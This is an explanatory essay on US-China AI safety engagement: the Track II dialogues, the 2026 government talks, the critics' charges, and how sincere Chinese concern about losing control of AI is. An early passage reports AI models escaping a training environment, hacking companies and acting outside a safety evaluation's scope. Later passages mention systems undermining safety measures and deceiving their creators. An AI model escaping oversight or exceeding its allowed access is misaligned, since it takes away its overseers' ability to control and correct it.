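# How AI Safety Researchers Defend Engagement with China

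## Who defends AI safety talks with China, and against what charges

The United States and China lead the world in building advanced AI, and each regards the other as its main rival. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019 to discuss AI's dangers, and the two governments have held their own talks on and off since 2024. Some Western national-security analysts call these meetings naive, because they expect Chinese delegates to make promises that Beijing will not keep. Others call them self-defeating, because discussing how to make AI safe may teach a rival how to make it more powerful. AI safety researchers who favour the meetings have answers to both complaints, some more convincing than others.

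People on both sides of the argument use "engagement" loosely. A useful definition is any deliberate exchange with Chinese counterparts on AI risk, from a scientists' workshop to a meeting of ministers. It need not involve joint work or an agreement, so showing that joint research with Chinese labs is dangerous does not show that talking is. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and talks between unofficial experts Track II, though officials on each side often follow the Track II talks. The distinction isn't sharp. For example, Fu Ying, a regular at the best-known Track II meetings, is a former vice foreign minister of China.

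A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worst cases researchers have in mind have not happened, but smaller failures of the same kind have. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund listed several from the summer of 2026 in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). In July, a group of OpenAI models escaped their training environment, then hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The failures were not limited to American companies, since Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

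### The experts' meetings

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing opened a Track II dialogue on AI. Yaqi Li, who mapped such networks in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), counted twelve rounds, held through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Private foundations fund the dialogue. Its most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Li calls the glossary modest. That is fair, but two governments will have trouble reaching other agreements if they mean different things by the same word.

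The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more ambitious. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first of them in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Yao are both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, whose text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023); CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They asked governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, and to define red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. Leading developers, they thought, should spend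 at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted countries to share advances in safety widely, which is just what people who worry about leakage would rather they did not do. (Leakage, in this debate, is the passing of knowledge in a safety exchange that helps a rival build stronger AI or reveals national-security information.)

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists set out their proposed red lines. They said nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The group then took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

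The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the most detailed plan. Nathan Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted it, printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In outline, experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only light testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to give its own government a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. An international body would bring the national safety authorities together and see that states adopt a minimum set of measures. It might eventually help enforce them, for instance by making access to markets depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted large independent funds for research on verification, meaning ways to check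 that a claim or commitment about AI is true without relying on the other side's word, such as outside audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The scientists did not assume that Chinese or American promises could be trusted on their own. But they still wanted funders to fund the verification methods, and much of the plan's later, more binding half depends on research that had not yet been done.

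Gardels compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957 and later won a Nobel Peace Prize for their influence on arms control. The comparison is flattering, but the first of the treaties that Gardels credits to Pugwash's influence, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference and still depended on governments wanting it.

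The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. Participants included Russell, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The group argued that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures, and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify. Li lists a fifth session, in London.

It is uncertain how much of this reaches governments. Li stresses that the researchers in the talks also advise their governments. But Li also finds that, in the US, Track II participants and the people who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly work in separate professional circles, and that there is no mechanism for adopting even the glossary's definitions in US technical standards.

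### The governments' meetings

Officials have met much less often. The first Track I meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Trump administration then showed little interest in restarting safety talks, and most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips.

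This changed in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. A newsletter article written soon after the visit, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes the agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze. The White House had not formally announced the agreement by then. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to talk about "when we are competing with each other", but moments later said he wanted some guardrails.

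US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has done most of the public explaining on the American side, described the talks' purpose narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. A government can want that without believing that a model might escape its developers' control, so the May agreement is weak evidence that Washington had adopted the scientists' view. It is also unclear whether the scientists' meetings contributed much to the agreement. When Bessent explained the talks to CNBC, he cited a jump in the power of American models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, as the prompt. Li, whose essay surveys the Track II world closely, had warned that a bilateral framework might not emerge at all under this administration.

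Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. The first exchange on record came about four months later. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that officials had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of economic talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Geneva is therefore no longer the only government meeting on the subject, although a tariff negotiation is an unusual setting for discussing AI that escapes human control.

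During Xi's state visit to Washington that same week, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the American name for it is the Super Intelligence Dialogue; Trump dislikes the term "AI". The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the two governments' texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

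On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human judgment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails that might cause the US to lose its lead. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still due.

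Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments hold to it, the pledge goes well beyond the nuclear one of 2024. The Chinese account is vaguer. In the Xinhua report that Guangming Online republished (Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi asks for closer coordination on AI's security risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but the report doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety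 Coordination* (2026). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Xinhua report mentions a session of the new dialogue. The two presidents should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The defenders

Bengio and Russell, the most prominent of the scientists, want governments to set strict rules for developers. At Ditchley, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system. Russell added that developers who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Such a rule would achieve little if it applied only in some countries, which is a large part of the case for including Chinese scientists in the talks.

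The policy researchers mostly want less. They work at places such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs the International Dialogues. The field is small. Fynn Heide signed the Ditchley statement as a GovAI researcher and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and Carnegie and Oxford Martin have published jointly with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose founder was once a GovAI affiliate. Much of the policy researchers' work is about which exchanges are worth having and which are too risky. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie has proposed about the least demanding form of cooperation, "safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own reasons while exchanging some information with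 the other.

Some Chinese experts hold a similar view. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. Xiao prefers technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, practice exercises for AI-related emergencies, and a way to communicate about incidents.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy group in Berkeley, wants an international agreement, with China included, to stop the development of superintelligence. This is far more than the other defenders of talks want. MIRI values talks because they might lead to such a treaty. It would see a well-run exchange of testing methods, which a policy researcher at Carnegie can count as a success in itself, as a small step toward a treaty that it thinks has to come soon.

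Some people defend talks by appealing to the critics' own concern, US security. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Li makes a similar case for Track II talks, arguing that Congress should treat them "as intelligence, not concession". One can accept this argument without believing that China is acting in good faith, or even that loss of control is a real risk. But a meeting that lets Americans learn about Chinese weaknesses presumably also lets China learn about American ones.

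Several defenders of talks, including researchers at IAPS, also support export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The administration has combined the two as well, and the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. Critics who picture the defenders as willing to give up America's lead for a joint statement are wrong about many of them, though not all.

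Few of the defenders name the critics they are answering. Li blames "security-competition think tanks" for the mood in Washington but doesn't name one. Welch opens by conceding that expectations for the September summit should be low, without attributing that view to anyone. Most of the "replies" to the national-security critique are therefore arguments that happen to address it, often in papers written for some other purpose, so it is easy to credit the defenders with an answer they never quite gave.

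### The charges

Five charges come up again and again.

1. Chinese officials and experts perform concern about losing control of AI for foreign audiences, and it does not guide what China does.
2. When a crisis comes, nobody in Beijing will pick up the phone, so a channel built in advance is worthless.
3. Beijing breaks its word, so an agreement would restrain only the United States.
4. Safety exchanges leak capability, because many safety techniques are dual use: what makes a system safer can also make it more capable or more useful for harm.
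5. China uses talks to win relief from export controls, or to stall while it catches up.

The first two charges amount to saying that talks are useless, and the last two that they do damage. The third can fit either group, depending on whether the United States gives anything up in return for the promise. The difference affects how much a defender has to prove. If talks are merely unlikely to work, they take up only a few days of officials' time, and even a modest chance of success may justify that. If they leak capability or lead the United States to give up chips, a modest chance is not enough. The first and fourth charges are also in some tension, since the fourth depends on Chinese counterparts being keen to learn from safety exchanges and the first on their not caring much about safety. A critic can hold both by saying that China wants the techniques for their other uses, but then the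 argument depends heavily on how dual-use the techniques really are.

The defenders give less attention to three further charges. One is that the safety community worried about rogue AI and neglected the security of AI labs against spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the underlying complaint about the labs themselves in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he wrote that they treated security as an afterthought and were effectively handing their secrets to China. A request made eight months earlier gives the defenders a partial answer. The Ditchley signatories, including Bengio and Russell, had asked governments to require independent audits of frontier developers' information security. However, this was one clause in a long list of requests, and it does not show that anyone pressed the labs very hard.

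Another charge is that loud warnings about AI's power show rivals how valuable it is. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) calls the general mechanism an "attention hazard", in which pointing at a dangerous idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public. No defender of talks seems to have answered this charge directly. It is a much weaker reason to keep quiet now that the American president posts "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media, as Welch notes. It may have been a stronger reason a decade ago, when few people outside the safety community were saying that AI would be decisive.

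The last charge is that Chinese participants have ties to the state or the military. Li writes in China Focus that the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, includes two bodies with direct government ties, and that Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. Li proposes that Chinese institutions publish their methods and open their governance to outside review. One could also reply that these people are worth talking to because they are close to the state, if the aim is to influence Beijing or to understand it. Neither reply does much to answer the charge of military ties. The chief executive of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise China's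 military. The defenders appear to have no specific answer to such cases, beyond keeping sensitive material out of the talks.

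## Whether Chinese concern about losing control of AI is real and shared

The defenders' usual answer to the first charge is to quote Chinese people who sound worried. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo, consists of little else. It has Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", and Andrew Yao warning that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. Such quotations are easy to find, and they are awkward for anyone who thinks that nobody in China cares. But they can't carry the whole argument. If shared concern is to be a reason for talks, four things have to be true:

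1. Influential people in China fear losing control of AI.
2. Their fear is sincere.
3. It is the same fear that Western researchers have.
4. It can affect what the Chinese state and Chinese companies do.

The answer differs for scientists, companies and the Party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs). Much confusion comes from treating a scientist's speech as evidence about the state, or a weak safeguard on a company's model as evidence about scientists.

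### Who is worried

Some people in Washington doubt that Chinese concern about AI is real. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, quotes the remark and gives plenty of reason to reject it. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, was already writing in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain and then improve themselves. He was hopeful, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

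In 2021 Huang, Wen Gao and colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They wrote that if such a system set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared countermeasures. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Gao's name on the paper mattered because Gao was then the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Around 2021 Yao also began raising the dangers of AGI in talks. In October 2023 Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, joined Bengio and Hinton in a paper that warned of human extinction.

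Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected statements by senior scientists and officials in both countries and found people on each side who worry about AI escaping human control. But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, starting from the Chinese terms for AGI, existential risk and alignment, and they say they did not try to characterise the debate about how likely those risks are. Their collection therefore shows that some eminent people hold this view, but not how common it is. MIRI's memo has the same limitation, and MIRI also has a treaty to promote. These sources also rely on some of the same statements and experts. The sentence about a catastrophic default appears in both Wasil and Durgin's collection and Sheehan's article, and Wasil and Durgin and MIRI both list Yi Zeng of the Chinese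 Academy of Sciences.

Eminent Chinese scientists also disagree with each other. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research effort to shift urgently towards safety.

Chinese officials as senior as Xi Jinping have publicly expressed concern about AI. China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi was more specific than either in his speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency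 response systems to keep AI under human control. He had never attended the conference before, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

China's leaders don't necessarily think about AI the way a safety researcher in Berkeley does. Matt Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that people in the United States fit every development into a story about approaching AGI, and that China's political leadership does not. Xi sees AI mainly as something that will improve a huge number of industries. A leader with that view can still worry about losing control of AI, just as a supporter of nuclear power can worry about meltdowns, but the worry will probably come second.

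The evidence is thinnest for companies. Sheehan notes that Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they think. What has emerged suggests ambition more than fear. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showing that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI.

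### Whether they mean it

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggested in The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) that Chinese statements on AI safety are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Later that month, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) described a diplomatic campaign by Beijing to shape AI norms while they are still unsettled. One example they gave was a panel on Capitol Hill, hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, at which the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Yi Zeng appeared by video. Xue and Zeng are also among the people defenders of talks quote most often.

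Fedasiuk has a good case, because China has had reasons to talk about AI safety other than fear of AI. Sheehan, who is sympathetic to the Chinese experts, points out that Beijing worried about being excluded from international rule-making and would have wanted to sign the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier risks from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, whatever it thought of the risks. Officials or their advisers have sometimes put such motives in writing. In September 2025 China's internet regulator published a safety governance framework that uses many phrases familiar from international AI safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, found that experts, in commentary published alongside the framework, said its purpose was to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand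 abroad. And according to The Economist, Chinese delegates at the 2024 Geneva talks refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, which they would probably not have done if they were really afraid of the danger.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They believe that the experts who lead it are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed it mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. A sceptic might point out that the English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, which translates as the China AI Development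 and Safety Research Network, puts development first.

China can benefit from expressing concern about losing control of AI and still mean it. To show that the concern is fake, Fedasiuk needs evidence that is consistent with pretense but not with sincere concern.

Chinese scientists mostly voice their concern about AI to Chinese audiences, which suggests that it isn't propaganda aimed at Americans. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that most of the statements it covers come from Chinese platforms, many from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and were not promoted in English. Huang's 2015 article was also written before worrying about superintelligence brought any diplomatic advantage.

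The same essay also gives less flattering reasons why Chinese experts might talk about AI safety. Some may do it to look like members of a global class of farsighted thinkers, which the essay describes as more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Others may have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of AI research in China, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Prominent people may also sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But Chinese intellectuals have a good deal of freedom to say what they think when the leadership has not settled on a view.

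This suggests giving more weight to early statements than to recent ones. No instruction from above explains why Huang and Gao wrote about loss of control in 2021, whereas an official who repeats the phrase after Xi's July 2026 speech may just be following his lead. Censorship also makes the lack of open protest poor evidence that people in China are relaxed about AI. Wang (2026) attributes the quiet of the Chinese debate to "control, not consent" in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*.

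The audience test gives a more mixed result for the Party-state. Xi, Ding and Zhang Jun were all speaking to international gatherings, but the Party also addressed AI safety in a document for its own officials. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, told the country to set up a system for overseeing AI safety. That instruction was probably not meant to impress Americans, since very few of them read plenum decisions.

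Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a long report from a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepts that AGI could bring a loss of control but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. A report written to impress Western safety researchers would probably have ranked it higher, so this looks like the honest opinion of people who believe in the risk but are not very frightened of it. Concordia AI promotes international cooperation on AI safety, so it also had no obvious interest in publicising that ranking.

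Private conversations might be better evidence than any of this. In April 2026 Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of IAPS spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, talking mainly about loss of control. Kelly is a former FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, and Beall was the first head of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so they are not as naive as critics of such trips tend to assume. The three spoke at two conferences and talked privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. They reported in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) that there is a basis for structured dialogue.

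Their account gives no examples of what the Chinese side said, though it describes in some detail what the three Americans presented, including a method that borrows from intelligence work to spot early warning signs of loss of control. Readers therefore can't tell whether the officials were worried or merely polite. If the officials were feigning concern, visiting Americans are also exactly the audience they would want to convince.

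Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has taken part in unofficial dialogues from the Chinese side. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao reports seeing many experts on both sides share similar concerns, and lists loss of control among the topics they discuss. This is first-hand testimony, though Xiao's work depends on such dialogues continuing.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. To preserve the American lead, he also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies' distillation of American models (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some American commentators concluded that China had rejected safety cooperation altogether.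 Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) disagree in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* The official attacks were overwhelmingly about the measures to preserve the American lead, and Sheehan and Zhuang argue that if a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will always answer the attack. This seems right, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Chinese officials fear AI.

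Outside government, the response was lukewarm, but far from a rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown unworkable, as many Americans did. But some influential members of the policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one possible response. Chinese technology media had also been quite receptive to an earlier essay on AI risk that Amodei published in January. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential WeChat account published an earnest and faithful summary the next day.

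On the whole, Fedasiuk's charge is wrong about the scientists and half right about the Party-state. Beijing plainly uses AI safety for diplomatic advantage, but the evidence also fits leaders who believe in the danger in a general way and think it is some distance off.

### What "safety" means in Chinese

Even sincere statements of concern about AI safety can mean different things, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Depending on context, "AI *anquan*" might refer to preventing a model from escaping human control, protecting it from hackers or stopping it from criticising the Communist Party. Sheehan translates ambiguous uses as "safety/security", which is accurate but leaves the reader to guess which meaning is intended.

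Colville's 2025 article for the China Media Project gives this problem the most weight. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed an AI safety pledge that proposed testing models with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" with Western developers on the need for safeguards. Colville compared it with a standard that China's internet regulator released a few months later. Ten of the seventeen companies had contributed to that standard, which had been in development since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it.

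The standard covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". It also requires red-teaming, for which developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. But a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement and partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard, classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and democratisation in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Colville then tested approved chatbots. Asked about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the DeepSeek and Zhipu models listed none and instead praised the government's efforts. A Zhipu model also denied that Taiwan had ever undergone democratisation, although Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

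Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the regulator and pass the regulator's standards. Political reliability is therefore a large part of what "safe" means at the one point where a developer has to prove something. So a defender can't fully answer Colville's argument by saying that China regulates political speech and also worries about rogue AI. Colville adds that some researchers' own lists of catastrophic AI risks include helping authoritarian governments to manipulate information. To that extent, a Chinese developer and a Western one may be working against each other when both say they are making AI safer.

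Still, *anquan* does not always mean censorship, and the surrounding text often shows which meaning is intended. Sheehan used that context to interpret the Third Plenum decision. Its clause on AI oversight sits in a subsection on public safety, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while a separate section covers content produced by generative AI. The Party's leaders were apparently thinking of something like an industrial disaster or an epidemic. Later official commentary was less clear. One explainer covered jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research into the safety and controllability of large models.

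The phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is also hard to read as a reference to censorship. An expert committee at the science ministry used it in 2021, and it appeared again in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and in the July 2026 speech. An older slogan, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", seems to have been mostly about national security and China's control over its own technology. Colville is right about the rules that bind companies, but some of the Party's most authoritative statements are, as Sheehan argues, about something other than censorship.

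Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of the two countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies, and read them in the original languages. Going line by line, they sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each addressed. They then graded the overlap between the countries as "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if it partly agreed but had clear differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

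The study is unusually useful for judging sincerity because the researchers left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency for users. They found moderate overlap on "dangerous capabilities", a broad category that runs from help with weapons to self-replication. That category included some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human control, but this was "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S.".

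The study does not prove that the two countries share a fear of losing control, because the main common ground it finds is on other topics. Even when both countries address the same hazard, their reasons may differ. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The benchmark tested whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon. A Chinese standards committee did mention AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, but dropped the reference from a later draft.

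The study has weaknesses that could bias its findings in different directions. The coding relied on judgement. Two of the researchers graded each case of overlap separately, then talked until they agreed, and they reported no statistical measure of their initial agreement. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding common ground. On the American side, 161 of 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump later revoked. The finding that the United States worried more than China about loss of control describes the United States as it was in early 2024.

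The Chinese side has also changed since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT released the most thorough revision of its benchmark so far, adding frontier risks. The two countries may well be closer than Siddiqui and colleagues found, partly because Chinese institutions started paying more attention and partly because US officials, for a time at least, no longer wanted to use the word "safety".

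The match is closer among scientists, though not exact. Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang was talking about neural networks that are unreliable and hard to direct, which is a real problem but very different from a system that resists shutdown. The 2021 paper by Huang, Gao and colleagues lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that "consciousness" there seems to cover what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and scheming. A Western reader could easily dismiss the passage as science fiction. Confusion over terms like these is a good reason for the glossary that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue produced.

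Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine AI software that rapidly improves itself. Someone who expects AGI to arrive slowly has less reason to accept painful limits now. In May 2026, Xiao singled out two dangers for particular attention, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, both of which would involve people misusing AI. Chinese and Western experts seem to recognise the same dangers, but they rank them differently, and loss of control generally ranks lower in China.

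### What the concern has changed

A speech can show that an idea has reached a leader and is now acceptable to say aloud, but not how much the leader would give up for it, because giving a speech requires almost no sacrifice. Judging that requires looking at actions that someone who didn't care would not have taken, such as delaying a release, funding research or imposing a rule that angers an important industry.

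Some scientists pass this test. Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, supports one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China and does much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Zhou's slogan is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, a "45-degree" line on a graph. Huang has said that people should invest as much in responding to risks as in development, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not produced much safety research. Both are sincere as far as anyone can tell, but only Zhou has spent much on safety.

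The scientists have also influenced the state's language. In China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help to develop policy. The phrase "always under human control", for example, went from a ministry's expert committee to Xi's speeches. It is less clear that the scientists have influenced much else. In 2024 Sheehan suggested that founding an institution to test frontier models, like the British and American institutes, would be a strong sign that China was serious. CnAISDA launched the following February, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would do any testing. Its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Several of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own safety tests, though Singer and colleagues found the quality sometimes hard to judge.

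Most of what the state has done since then is preparation. The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan covers AI security incidents, and a standards body has written guidelines for AI emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly, and that a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. A national standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety. In 2026 a standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which maps eleven threats and proposes eight standards. This work is serious and comes closer to addressing loss of control than the older rules did, but the proposed standards do not yet require developers to do anything.

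China can write binding rules quickly when its leaders want them. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers both the agents report and a finished regulation on AI companions, which bans virtual-partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under fourteen. Older rules on political content apply to every model legally on the market. China could therefore also require developers to test whether a model evades oversight, but it has apparently not treated that as equally pressing.

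ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the Trump administration's step towards regulation in 2026 as thirty days of voluntary oversight before a model's deployment. If the lack of a binding rule proved that a government did not really fear losing control of AI, it would prove this about the United States as well as China.

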